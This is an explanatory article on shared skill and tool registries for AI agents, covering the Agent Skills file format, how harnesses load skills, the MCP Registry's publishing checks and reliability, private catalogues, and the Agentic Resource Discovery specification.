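# Shared skill and tool registries for AI agents

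## What agents share through a registry

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and acting on the results. Skill and tool registries are searchable catalogues where agents, or the people who run them, can get skills and tools that others built. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. A tool server is a program that gives agents access to functions or data, such as a search of a firm's customer records. Agents can start using both while they run, so many agents can use a procedure that one person or agent worked out, without anyone retraining a model.

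### Models, harnesses and instances

The model is only one part of an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, describes a model as a component that takes in text and puts out text, keeps no memory between calls and stops once it has answered. The harness is the software around the model that calls it, carries out its tool calls, supplies files and memory, and decides when to stop. The glossary summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness". Usage has not settled, and some engineers use "harness" only for the loop that runs the model and call the instructions and tool descriptions a "scaffold". The broad sense, in which the harness is everything except the model, is more useful for registries.

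An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, working for one user or on one task. Thousands of instances may run the same configuration (a particular model in a particular harness) at once, but by default they learn nothing from one another. Each works from its context window, the text the model can read at a given step, and that text is normally lost when the session ends.

Such an agent can gain an ability in three ways. Its developers can retrain the model, which changes its weights (the numerical parameters learned during training). Someone can also give the agent a procedure to read, or connect it to a tool it can call.

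Storing knowledge in a model's weights has advantages, as Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their review of the field, *Externalization in LLM Agents*. The model can answer without looking anything up, and one set of weights covers medicine, poetry and debugging. But weights are hard to change in one place. To correct a single fact, developers must retrain the model, edit its weights or patch it with further training, and each of these can disturb other abilities. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that the routines agents need also depend on particular tools, interfaces and office conventions, which change faster than anyone retrains a model.

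A written procedure avoids the retraining but takes up room in the context window. Zhou and colleagues point out that long inputs can make a model's answers worse, because models attend unevenly to the text. Harnesses therefore tend to load skills by progressive disclosure, giving the model only a skill's name and description at first and the rest if the task needs it.

Agents share only procedures and tools through these registries. Small sets of extra model weights are a borderline case. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, found the word "skill" used for six kinds of object, including these weights. Such weights work only with the model they were made for, so they are poorly suited to a registry that serves many models.

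The line between a skill and a tool matters more. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, another survey, treat a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions of its own. They define a skill as a tuple of four parts:

S = (C, π, T, R)

C is the applicability condition, which tests whether the skill suits the current goal and situation. π is the policy, which picks the next action (or another skill) based on what the agent has seen and done so far. T is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded. R is the interface, which consists of a name, inputs and outputs. A skill may call several tools. Most real skills are less tidy than this definition, because they are largely prose that a model has to interpret. Anthropic's launch article, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), compares writing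 a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire, which is closer to what people publish.

### Learning once

Suppose a company's system for filing incident reports is awkward. It drops attachments unless the user enters a department code first, and it displays a success message even when the filing has failed. An agent instance without instructions needs forty steps to work this out and file a report. It then writes the procedure to a file: enter the code, add the attachments, and look up the report number afterwards to make sure it exists. A thousand other instances load the file, and each submits its report in eight steps.

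Suppose the procedure takes d steps to discover and f steps to follow, and writing and checking the file takes w steps. Then n agents working alone take nd steps in total, while n agents sharing the file take nf + w. Sharing saves steps whenever n(d − f) > w. With the invented figures above, a thousand agents take 8,000 steps to follow the file instead of 40,000 to discover the procedure separately, so sharing saves steps as long as writing and checking the file takes fewer than 32,000. Sharing also multiplies mistakes. If the file leaves out the last check, a thousand agents may report success on filings that failed.

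Without a skill file, each instance of an agent starts from scratch. Jiang and colleagues describe a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of error a hundred times and still treats the next one as new. To avoid this, users can follow Anthropic's advice and ask Claude, while it works on a task, to record what worked and what went wrong in a skill it can use later.

Experiments in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) support the principle. They used a shared store of trajectories, the step-by-step records of agent sessions. Between 35 and 37 agents contributed to the store and 34 drew on it. The test environments were ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text, and WebArena, which sets tasks on websites. The store kept only successful runs, cut into short stretches. An agent in the middle of a task searched for a stretch that began in a situation like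 its own and received the next few actions that had worked there. Agents with access to the store completed more tasks in fewer steps, with no joint training. Both weaker and stronger agents improved, and the benefit increased as the store grew.

The store contained no solution to any test task, though some test tasks shared a type, a floor plan or a website with stored tasks. This makes the setup a fair model of the incident-report case, where everyone faces the same system, but weaker evidence about work unlike anything in the store. Raw trajectories are also cruder than skills, since nobody has distilled them into general instructions.

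### Copies and services

A user who installs a skill gets a copy, which they can read, edit or keep unchanged. The copy keeps working even if its maker stops maintaining it, but it can also become outdated. If a company redesigns its reporting system, for example, every installed copy of a skill for using that system is wrong until someone replaces it.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, traced the histories of 84,200 skills in 7,776 repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, through 750,898 recorded changes. Most skills received limited maintenance after they were created. Frequent revision was concentrated in a small group of complex skills tied to particular software projects, which need updating because the projects keep changing. These results may overstate how well skills in general are maintained, because the researchers left out every skill file with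 three or fewer recorded changes in order to have histories they could analyse.

Someone could instead build a tool server with one function, "file a report". The agent supplies the text and attachments, and the server handles the department code. When the reporting system changes, the operator updates the server, and every connected agent uses the new version at its next call. Users have no copy that can go out of date, but they depend on the operator, who can improve the service, charge for it, withdraw it or make it worse. Badhe and colleagues note that users can revise a skill themselves, while only whoever runs the server can modify a tool. They also consider tools easier to verify before use, because a tool has a formal description of its inputs and outputs. But that description does not show what the operator's code does with the inputs.

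The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for such servers, blurs the division a little. Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, explained that the first working version ran servers as processes on the user's own computer, each presenting a list of tools that the model could call. A user who runs a local server has a copy of the program, which can become outdated like any other copy. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* also promised toolkits for remote servers that could serve a whole organisation, and the operator of a remote server keeps full control. Skills can also blur the division, since a script in a skill may call an outside service. So whether something is called a "skill" or a "tool" does not by itself determine who can change an agent's behaviour after installation.

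### Pull and push

Distribution also raises the problem of who controls what is installed. In pull distribution, each user or agent chooses and installs items, while in push distribution a central service sends items or updates to every connected agent. Anthropic's *Skills for organizations, partners, the ecosystem*, from December 2025, introduced both for Claude. Users could browse a directory of skills from firms such as Notion, Figma and Atlassian and turn on the ones they wanted. Administrators of business accounts could also provision a skill centrally, which turned it on by default for every user in the organisation, though any user could switch it off.

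Push is attractive for the incident-report procedure because one administrator corrects the file and nobody goes on using the old one. But push also delivers a faulty version to everyone at about the same time, whereas under pull it first reaches the people who happen to install it, and some of them may notice the fault before the rest update.

Plugins can work either way. A plugin is an installable bundle for one harness and may contain several skills, tool servers and settings. In the same announcement, Cody De Arkland of the software company Sentry valued plugins because they made skills easy to ship and keep updated.

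A registry can serve both kinds of distribution. The simplest registry is a catalogue that people or programs query, and the items it lists may be stored elsewhere. A marketplace adds a storefront with rankings, reviews and sometimes payment.

### From Voyager to an open standard

The idea of a skill library is older than the registries. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft using GPT-4, without changing the model's weights. For each task, GPT-4 wrote a short program, ran it, and revised it based on errors and what happened in the game. Once a second GPT-4 agent judged that the program had completed the task, Voyager stored it under a description. For each new task, Voyager retrieved the five most relevant programs and could combine them into larger ones.

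The researchers then emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it three attempts at each of four new tasks. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all twelve attempts and needed an average of about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in eleven and needed about 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mainly made it faster. The team also tested AutoGPT, a different agent that they had rebuilt on the same model. It failed all twelve attempts by itself but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but this is an early case of one agent's stored procedures giving another agent an ability it had not shown before.

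Voyager was one agent learning for itself, and the transfer to AutoGPT was a side experiment. Ways for strangers to share came later, mostly from industry. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 so that developers could write to one protocol instead of building a separate connector for each data source. In September 2025 the protocol's maintainers opened a preview of the MCP Registry, a public catalogue of servers. Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard in December, aiming to let the same skill work on any company's platform. The news site The Decoder reported in its coverage of the December release that OpenAI had already adopted skills. Research on groups of agents has since taken up Voyager's theme. The system in *OpenKAGE* (2026) merges several agents' written experience into a shared graph every few days. It joins duplicates, records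 which findings more than one agent has confirmed, and reconciles findings that conflict.

### The agent or the ecosystem

These developments raise the question of whether capability now grows in the single agent or in the ecosystem of agents, skills, tools and registries around it. Kim and colleagues favor the ecosystem view, describing capability that accumulates across a population. So does Li, who describes a shared library as a possible interface between individual and collective learning. The strongest version of this view is the patchwork AGI hypothesis that general capability could arise in a network of agents even if none of them is general on its own.

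Two considerations count against this. First, retraining is also a way of learning something once, since a better model improves every instance that runs it. Registries also let outsiders contribute, and those contributions can reach instances of different models in different harnesses. Second, a shared procedure may save effort without extending what agents can do. If a capable model would have worked out the reporting system anyway, the file is a convenience, and the ability still comes from the model. Zhou and colleagues believe that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changes to the systems around the model, but this is their interpretation of the literature they reviewed, and it needs to be measured. Good evidence that sharing extends what agents can do would be agents that fail alone but succeed with something made elsewhere, and shared libraries that improve with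 use.

Four things matter about any registry: what it shares, who made each item, how items reach an agent, and who checks them. A copied procedure goes out of date on the user's side, while a service changes on the operator's side. The maker may be a human expert, a stranger with no record, or an agent writing down its own experience. A good skill adds nothing if no search finds it. As for checking, according to the launch announcement from Model Context Protocol (2025), registry entries are self-reported by server maintainers. Community members can flag spam, malicious code or impersonation, and the registry's maintainers can then remove the entry. In its launch article for skills, Anthropic tells users to install only from trusted sources and to audit anything else by reading the bundled files and watching for instructions that send the agent to outside addresses.

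## The Agent Skills format: one folder that many agents can read

Agents from rival companies can share a written procedure only if each harness can find it and identify its purpose. Anthropic's Agent Skills format makes this possible with very few rules. Its *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing at least a file named SKILL.md. The file starts with labelled fields in YAML, a notation for structured data, between two lines of three hyphens. The body below them contains instructions in Markdown (ordinary text with simple marks for headings and lists).

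Every skill needs a name and a description. The name may contain up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, and must match the name of the folder. The description may run to 1,024 characters and should explain what the skill does and when to use it. Authors can also add a license, a note on compatibility, free-form metadata and an experimental list of pre-approved tools. They can write the body however they like, though the specification recommends keeping SKILL.md under 500 lines and moving details into other files. By convention, a "scripts" folder holds code the agent can run, "references" holds documents it can consult, and "assets" holds materials such as templates and lookup tables.

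A skill for the awkward incident-reporting system described earlier could consist of three files:

```text
file-incident-report/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── check_report.py
└── references/
    └── departments.md
```

This invented SKILL.md would be enough:

```markdown
---
name: file-incident-report
description: Files incident reports in the company's reporting system and confirms that they arrived. Use when the user wants to report an accident, injury, near miss or equipment failure.
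compatibility: Requires Python 3 and access to the company network
metadata:
  author: facilities-team
  version: "1.2"
---

# Filing an incident report

1. Ask for the date, the place and what happened, if the user has not said.
2. Look up the department code in references/departments.md.
3. Enter the code before adding attachments. Otherwise the system drops them.
4. Submit the report and note its number.
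5. Run `python scripts/check_report.py NUMBER`. If it prints NOT FOUND,
   the filing failed, even if the website displayed a success message.
   Go back to step 3.
```

### Loading a skill in three stages

*How to add skills support to your agent*, Agent Skills' official guide for harness developers, describes progressive disclosure in three stages. First, when a session starts, the harness searches its skill folders, reads the fields at the top of each SKILL.md, and puts every name and description into the model's context, often with the file's path. The skill above would take perhaps 60 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word). Its instructions, department list and script stay on disk.

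Suppose a user now writes that a shelf collapsed in the warehouse, that nobody was hurt, and that somebody should report it. The skill's description doesn't include the words "shelf" or "warehouse". Most harnesses rely on the model's judgment rather than keyword matching, so the model has to classify the collapse as an equipment failure or a near miss. If it does, it loads the whole body of SKILL.md into the context, using either its file-reading tool or a special tool for loading skills. This second stage adds about 150 tokens here. Users can also skip the matching and call a skill by name.

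In the third stage, the model opens the other files that the body refers to. It reads departments.md to find the warehouse's code, which adds that file's text to the context. After submitting the report, it runs check_report.py. Only the command and the script's output enter the context, so the model never has to read the script, however long it is. Anthropic's PDF skill, for example, includes a Python script that extracts a form's fields, and Claude can run it without loading the script or the PDF into context. Code also gives the same result every time, which is useful for checks that a model might otherwise do unreliably.

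The second stage depends on the model recognizing that it needs the skill. *Skills Over MCP* (Jones, 2026) describes early experiments by a working group that wants tool servers to supply skills along with their tools. Models often used the tools without reading the available skills, and sometimes failed before they found the instructions. Telling agents to read the skill first helped, but they did so less reliably as the context grew. So an installed skill adds a capability only some of the time, depending on the model and the wording of the description.

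A skill can also drop out of the context after loading, because many harnesses shorten or summarize older messages when a session runs long. The guide recommends exempting skills, because an agent that loses its instructions carries on without them and no error appears. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps the first 5,000 tokens of each skill used. It starts with the most recently used skill and keeps up to 25,000 tokens in total, a limit that five long skills would reach.

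### The context that fifty skills take up

According to the guide, a catalogue entry uses roughly 50 to 100 tokens, and the recommended length for a skill's body is less than 5,000 tokens. The table below applies these numbers to an agent with 50 skills and a context window of 200,000 tokens. Its figures are illustrative because the window size and the 2,000-token body are assumptions, and it leaves out reference files and script output.

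| What the context holds | Tokens | Share of the window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 names and descriptions | 2,500–5,000 | 1–3% |
| The same, plus one body of 2,000 tokens | 4,500–7,000 | 2–4% |
| The same, plus all 50 bodies at 2,000 tokens each | 102,500–105,000 | 51–53% |
| The same, plus all 50 bodies at 5,000 tokens each | 252,500–255,000 | More than the window holds |

Even short descriptions use up context. OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a cap on the initial list of roughly 2% of the context window. In the example, that comes to 4,000 tokens, or 80 for each of the 50 skills. When the list is too long, Codex first shortens the descriptions, and with a very large set it may leave out some skills and display a warning. A thousand skills would get four tokens each, too few for many of their names. Progressive disclosure therefore suits the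 dozens of skills that someone has already installed. To choose from a large public registry, an agent or its user must first search it outside the context, and the specification has no rules for that search.

### From Anthropic's feature to a shared standard

OpenAI began to adopt skills before there was a standard. The software developer Willison found that OpenAI had quietly added experimental support for skills to the code of Codex's command-line version. Anthropic opened the format on December 18, 2025, two months after launching skills for its own products. VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard* described this as a strategic bet that sharing the technology would strengthen Anthropic's position in business software. The standard's homepage did not list OpenAI among the adopters at first (Willison, 2025), but it showed the Codex logo by December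 20.

By April 2026, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 products. Two were Anthropic's own, Claude and Claude Code. Several others competed directly with these, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Amazon's Kiro and Mistral's Vibe. The list also included products from the data companies Databricks and Snowflake. One entry, Laravel Boost, supplies skills to coding agents but is not an agent itself, so the total slightly overstates the number of agents that read skills. Users also cannot tell from a listing how much of the format a product supports.

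The main competitors still support the format and have begun to agree on where skills should go. The client guide suggests a folder called .agents/skills inside each project, though the specification does not prescribe a location. In a comparison dated July 17, *Agent Skills Standardized the File Format* (2026) found that Codex, Cursor, OpenCode, Gemini CLI and three versions of Google's Antigravity all searched that folder. Among the mainstream local products compared, only Claude Code did not. It searches its own .claude/skills folder, so a team that uses it alongside Codex has to link the two folders. The standard allows this, but it is an odd choice for Anthropic, which makes Claude Code and maintains the standard.

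### Why text travels between models

Developers can also teach a model a procedure by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples. The changed weights do not carry over to another model, which may have a different number or size of layers. Even a model of the same shape will have stored what it learned differently. Many companies also keep the weights of their best models private, so an outsider could not install the change.

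A skill reaches the model as text input, which every language model accepts, and doesn't change the model's weights. Two models may split "enter the department code first" into different tokens, but both have learned enough English to act on it. The script is portable too, since Python runs check_report.py the same way whichever model issued the command.

Willison had Claude Opus 4.5 write a skill for creating plugins for Datasette, his data-publishing tool, then copied it into Codex's skills folder with one command. *Building an internal agent* describes a company that added skill support to its own harness so it could switch between model providers. If it had fine-tuned one provider's model instead, it would have had to repeat the training after every switch.

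However, text can't convey everything that a model's weights can, because training can produce abilities that nobody knows how to write down. A written procedure also helps only a model that is good enough to follow it. The shared format lets a second agent read the incident-report skill, but only experiments can show whether the skill helps that agent as much as it helped the first.

### What the format leaves open

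Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also heavily under-specified. Because it specifies so little, a vendor can support the format with little more than a program that reads the fields and a tool that opens files, and competitors did not have to agree on anything harder. They have since handled the unspecified parts in different ways.

Suppose the company wants agents to file incident reports only when a user calls the skill by name. In Claude Code, the author adds the disable-model-invocation field to SKILL.md. For Codex, the author turns off "implicit invocation" in a separate file, agents/openai.yaml. Gemini CLI reads the standard parts of the skill but ignores Claude Code's field, so its model can still propose the skill unprompted, although the user has to confirm before it loads. A shared skill can therefore reach many agents that don't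 apply its author's restrictions, and *Agent Skills Standardized the File Format* warns teams not to treat Claude Code's fields as security rules that hold in other harnesses.

Other extensions cause ordinary malfunctions. Claude Code accepts a SKILL.md without a description and uses the first paragraph of the body instead, while the client guide advises harnesses to skip such a file. Claude Code can also run a command written into SKILL.md and insert the output before the model reads the text. A harness without this feature would pass the raw line to the model. Products also differ in which skill they use when two have the same name. The guide calls it a universal convention for a project's skill to override the user's personal one, but Claude Code does the opposite, and Codex can show both. Two colleagues with identical folders could therefore be working from different instructions if they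 use different products.

#### Versions and dependencies

The format has no version field. The "1.2" in the example is under metadata, where authors can store anything and which harnesses can ignore. The specification does not define how a harness should check for updates, or how an administrator could keep everyone on a version the company has tested. If the reporting system changes, the format provides no way to alert people who installed the old skill.

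The proposal Jones describes might help with this. A tool server would offer skills as documents that agents read over the connection, so nobody would be left with an outdated copy, but users would depend on the operator instead. The working group had not decided whether harnesses should trust such skills automatically, or whether administrators should be able to approve, block or pin them.

The format's only field for dependencies is compatibility, which holds up to 500 characters of prose. A person or a model can read "Requires Python 3" there, but installers don't have to act on it, and a skill has no standard way to require another skill or a tool server. Codex lets skill authors declare tool servers in its own openai.yaml file. In August, *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) presented a more general remedy called Agent Plugins 1.0. Representatives of Amazon,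 Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel jointly developed this package format, which puts skills and tool server settings into one folder. It leaves installation and updates to each product.

Scripts can also fail because the specification does not set the folder from which a harness runs them. The example's command is written to run from the skill's own folder, so it may fail in a harness that starts in the user's project, unless the model fills in the full path. Tool names also differ between harnesses, so an author should write "read the file" rather than name one product's file-reading tool.

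#### Permissions and authorship

In Claude Code, the allowed-tools field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user, but every other tool is still available under the usual settings. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad access this way and tells users to review a project's skills before marking its folder as trusted. In the specification, the field is marked experimental and support for it may vary. Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Antigravity each apply their own permission rules, independently of the skill format, so the same script might run immediately in one harness, wait for approval in another and fail in a third that blocks network access.

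The format also gives users no proof of who wrote a skill. The example names "facilities-team" as its author, but anyone could type that. A draft convention led by the internet company Cloudflare addresses part of the problem. *Agent Skills discovery*, on specification.website, explains that a website publishes an index of its skills, each with a SHA-256 digest (a short code computed from the file's contents). An agent that downloads a skill can recompute the digest to confirm that the file matches the index. However, an attacker who controls the website could replace both the skill and its digest, and a correct digest does not identify the author. Agent Plugins does not prove authorship either. Kirschner lists publisher identity and signatures among the matters that the package format leaves to others. Someone who finds file-incident-report in a public registry has to rely on any checks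 the registry makes or read the files.

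## The MCP Registry: a shared catalogue of tools

A skill contains instructions for using tools that an agent already has, while an MCP server gives the agent new tools. When a harness connects to a server, it receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a formal definition of its inputs, and puts this list into the model's context. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) collected the tool lists of 195 working servers. The median server had eight tools and the largest had 300.

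To connect to a server, a harness needs the server's address or the command that starts it. The official MCP Registry, which opened in preview on September 8, 2025, collects these details for public servers. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, which runs a directory of servers. The registry stores descriptions and addresses but not the servers' code.

### How a server gets into the registry

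Suppose the vendor of the awkward incident-reporting system wants to help its customers' agents. It writes a small program that checks a draft report for missing fields and uploads it to npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. To list the program in the registry, the vendor describes it in a file called server.json:

```json
{
  "name": "com.example/report-checker",
  "title": "Report Checker",
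  "description": "Checks a draft incident report for missing fields",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "example-report-checker",
      "version": "1.2.0",
      "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The "packages" field points to the program on npm, and "stdio" means the harness runs it on the user's computer and exchanges text with it directly.

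The vendor then has to prove it can use the name. Server names start with a reversed web domain, so only whoever controls example.com can publish under com.example. A publisher proves control by adding a record to the domain's DNS settings or putting a file on its website. Developers without a domain can log in to GitHub instead, which lets a user named "alice" publish under io.github.alice.

Finally, the vendor runs the publishing command described in Model Context Protocol's *Registry CLI Tool*. The command checks that the vendor has the right to use the name and owns the package. For npm, the package's settings file must contain the server's registry name, which makes it harder for a stranger to list the package as their own. If the checks succeed, the entry appears in the registry's API, which other programs can query.

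These checks establish who controls a name, but not whether the program works or is safe. A fraudster could buy a domain that looks like the vendor's and pass them all. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry leaves security scanning to npm and other package stores, and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. Stolen credentials are another risk. Model Context Protocol warns that anyone with a registry token for a GitHub organisation can publish and overwrite any server in that organisation's namespace.

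Publishers cannot edit a published version of an entry, so they correct mistakes by publishing a new version. They also cannot currently delete a server, according to the Model Context Protocol FAQ. These restrictions apply only to the metadata, so the package or website behind an entry can still change or disappear.

### A local package and a remote service

Suppose the vendor also wants agents to file reports, which requires access to the reporting system's database. It runs this second server on its own computers, and the server.json file gives a web address instead of a package:

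```json
"remotes": [
  {
    "type": "streamable-http",
    "url": "https://mcp.example.com/reports"
  }
]
```

The two servers look much the same to a model, since both appear as tools with descriptions. As with the copies and services described earlier, they differ in who controls them:

| | Report checker (local package) | Report filing (remote service) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the capability | The user, who has a copy of the program | The vendor; the user has only an address |
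| What the program can reach | The user's files and network, unless the harness restricts it | Whatever the agent sends, and the vendor's own systems |
| How an update arrives | The harness has to fetch the new version | The vendor changes the program, and the next call uses it |
| What happens if the vendor withdraws it | Installed copies keep working | The tool stops working for everyone |

Many local servers are less independent than the report checker, because they only pass requests to an online service. Of 400 local servers that Afsar tried to start, 53 needed credentials, which suggests that they rely on an account elsewhere. If the online service closes, a copy of the local server is of little use.

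Users may not notice when a remote service changes. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a census of the registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. In 370 cases, the server kept its name but moved its remote address to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a connected client can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify users of the move.

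Other changes don't appear in the registry because it doesn't record tool definitions. Kraishan found none in the registry's 72,606 version records. If the vendor changed its filing tool to send a copy of every report to an insurer, the registry entry could stay the same. Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions and that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to a new host. Until then, a client could store the original host and alert the user if it changes.

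Kraishan also reports that 40.6% of servers with several versions changed silently, keeping the same identifiers while the meaning or destination changed. This sounds worse than it is, because the figure includes rewritten descriptions, which were the most common change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the whole registry, including servers with only one version, for 89 days. It found much slower turnover, with only 3.3% of descriptions changing within 30 days.

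Remote servers can also become unreachable within days. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of servers reachable over the internet, confirmed 464 servers in one round of tests and could no longer reach 193 of them about three days later. Many were temporary deployments on shared hosting platforms. The sample did not come from the registry, so the rate may be lower for servers that someone took the trouble to list.

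### How much of the catalogue works

The registry is still in preview, and its documentation still warns of breaking changes and data resets. The working group's *Registry Charter* (Model Context Protocol, April 2026) lists a stable first version of the API among its tasks, but marks it as "Ideating" and gives no target date. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published on November 24, includes a timeline of the protocol whose only registry milestone is the September 2025 preview.

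Publishers have been adding servers without waiting for a stable version. Afsar counted 16,548 servers on July 14, 2026, and 24,135 on August 22, a 46% increase in 39 days. Over the same period, the share of servers offered only as remote services rose from 43% to 50%, while the share offered only as local packages fell from 50% to 44%. Two counts can't establish a trend, but by August remote service operators fully controlled about half of the listed servers.

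Many of the listed local servers do not run. Afsar randomly selected 400 from 7,258 active servers that users install through npm, and tried to start each one once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything. Only 195 (48.8%) completed the opening exchange of messages. Of the rest, 150 failed to complete it, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. The true share of usable servers is probably higher, since some failures may have been temporary. If all 53 servers worked once given credentials, the share would be 62%. Afsar did not test remote servers, so these figures cover less than a third of the registry.

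Afsar also ran the test on 24 well-known servers, and 16 started. This suggests that studies of popular servers make the registry look more reliable than it is, although 24 servers are too few to measure the difference precisely.

Afsar compared the wording of 2,756 distinct tools and found no close matches between different servers, which suggests that the working servers offer different things. But this method misses tools that do the same job under different descriptions, and an earlier study that Afsar cites found extensive copying in the code of MCP servers. The number of listings is therefore a poor measure of how many distinct capabilities the registry offers agents.

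### Curated lists and private registries

The registry's maintainers intend harnesses to query other catalogues, called subregistries, instead of the registry itself. They expect subregistries to copy the registry's data regularly, perhaps once an hour. A subregistry can leave out entries or add ratings, then offer the result to harnesses through the same API. The registry's charter bars it from ranking servers for users, so subregistries have to do this.

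GitHub launched its own MCP Registry on September 16, 2025, eight days after the official registry's preview. It is a curated directory that sorts servers by GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) and community activity, and users can install a server in the VS Code editor with one click. At launch, GitHub planned for servers in the official registry to appear in its own automatically. However, GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers to add their server to the official registry and then email GitHub to ask for inclusion, so GitHub still decides which servers its users see.

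Stars are a weak guide to security. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no correlation between a server's stars and the number of weaknesses flagged, although 7.5% of the most popular tenth had serious warnings, compared with 11.1% of all servers. However, only 56% of the warnings that Kraishan checked by hand were real.

The official registry accepts only servers that the public can install or reach, so a company that builds tools for its own staff needs a private catalogue, which several software firms now sell. Kong (2026) advertises a directory of approved tools that also records which internal systems each tool depends on. SnapLogic (2026) introduced a searchable catalogue in November so that developers could find and reuse servers their colleagues had built. These descriptions come from the vendors and do not show how often developers reuse tools.

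A private catalogue can also update automatically. Zuplo's *An MCP Server Registry Built Into Your Gateway* (2026) describes the company's gateway, a program that all tool calls pass through and that generates the catalogue from its current connections. When an administrator removes a connection, the server disappears from the list. Although the official registry's API has no stable first version yet, Zuplo already uses version 0.1, which the maintainers have frozen.

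Listing approved servers does not by itself stop an agent from using others. Most registries do not enforce permissions for particular users or tools, so a company also needs a gateway or similar control (Doerrfeld, 2026, *MCP Registry vs. MCP Gateway*). Salesforce builds such a control into its agent product. Administrators choose which servers their organisation can register and which tools on those servers are available, according to *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production* (aicentral). Controlling individual tools is useful because one server may offer a tool that reads customer records and another that deletes them.

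One American city government uses the same format to publish a list of eleven servers, all under the names of established suppliers such as Amazon, GitHub and Slack. Lists this short greatly reduce the number of capabilities that can spread through the public registry. The vendor could publish its report checker in minutes, but agents in an organisation that enforces a list could use it only after someone there had approved it.

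### Catalogues on an organisation's own domain

For all these registries, someone has to submit or add each server. In June 2026 a group of companies including Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Hugging Face announced Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), an open specification that takes a different approach. An organisation publishes a catalogue on its own web domain, and search services find it there.

The vendor would put a file called ai-catalog.json at a fixed address on example.com. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* explains that each entry in the file has an identifier, a display name and a media type, which shows the kind of resource. Entries can describe tool servers, skills and other agents, and can include sample requests, such as "file an accident report", to help a search service match them to tasks.

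ARD registries then work much like web search engines. They read the published catalogues, index them and answer queries. Every registry must accept searches in plain language. In an example from Agent Finder, an agent searches for "book me a flight to Tokyo" and asks for up to three MCP servers. The reply lists a server called Travel Concierge, with its address and a relevance score of 95 out of 100. It also refers the agent to another registry, which the agent can search next. The agent can instead ask the first registry to merge in results from others. With this arrangement, known as federation, no single registry has to list everything.

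Once the agent has chosen a server, it connects through MCP, and ARD has no further role. *AGTP-ARD* (2026), a draft extension to the specification, notes that ARD leaves login to the tool's own protocol. An agent could therefore find the right booking service but be unable to use it without the user's account.

An agent's first evidence of who published a catalogue is its domain. A catalogue on acme.com comes from whoever controls acme.com. A publisher can add a trust manifest with evidence of its identity, security certifications and cryptographic signatures. Together, these help an agent confirm that it is dealing with the real Acme, but Acme's tool may still be faulty or harmful. A malicious listing could also match the flight request perfectly, so the specification forbids clients from treating relevance scores as a measure of trust. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026), an independent review,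 praises the specification for making this rule explicit.

### When the agent chooses the tool

Google gives the example of an agent investigating a failure in a live computer system. It might need monitoring data, a record of recent software releases, support tickets and perhaps a specialised troubleshooting agent. Usually, someone has to anticipate these needs and connect the tools beforehand. With ARD, the agent could search for each one when it needs it.

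GitHub released a version of this for its Copilot agent on June 17, 2026. When the user describes a task, Copilot searches an index and loads suitable tools or skills. Because the search happens outside the model's context, Copilot can choose from far more tools than a harness could list there.

It also changes how tools are selected. A person installing a server can ask colleagues about it, test it and then use it for months. An agent searching during a task chooses again each time, and may have little information beyond the publishers' own descriptions. Agents may therefore never find a useful tool if its description is vague, and many could choose a tool because its description is exaggerated. Two instances of the same agent could also choose different tools for the same job, which would make errors harder to trace.

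Agents often lack basic safety information too. MCP has optional labels for tools, such as "read-only" and "destructive", but Afsar found none on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools offered by working servers. If the vendor's server had an unlabelled tool called "reset_report", an agent encountering it for the first time might not know whether it cleared a form or deleted a filed report.

People can still limit the agent's choice by deciding where it searches. GitHub (2026) lets users choose which registry Copilot searches, so a company could restrict it to an approved catalogue. GitHub also says the ranked results help users decide what to install, so a person could still make the final decision. But Microsoft describes the same feature as letting Copilot discover and call tools while it runs. The amount of human review therefore depends on how an organisation sets up the agent, and ARD does not determine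 it.

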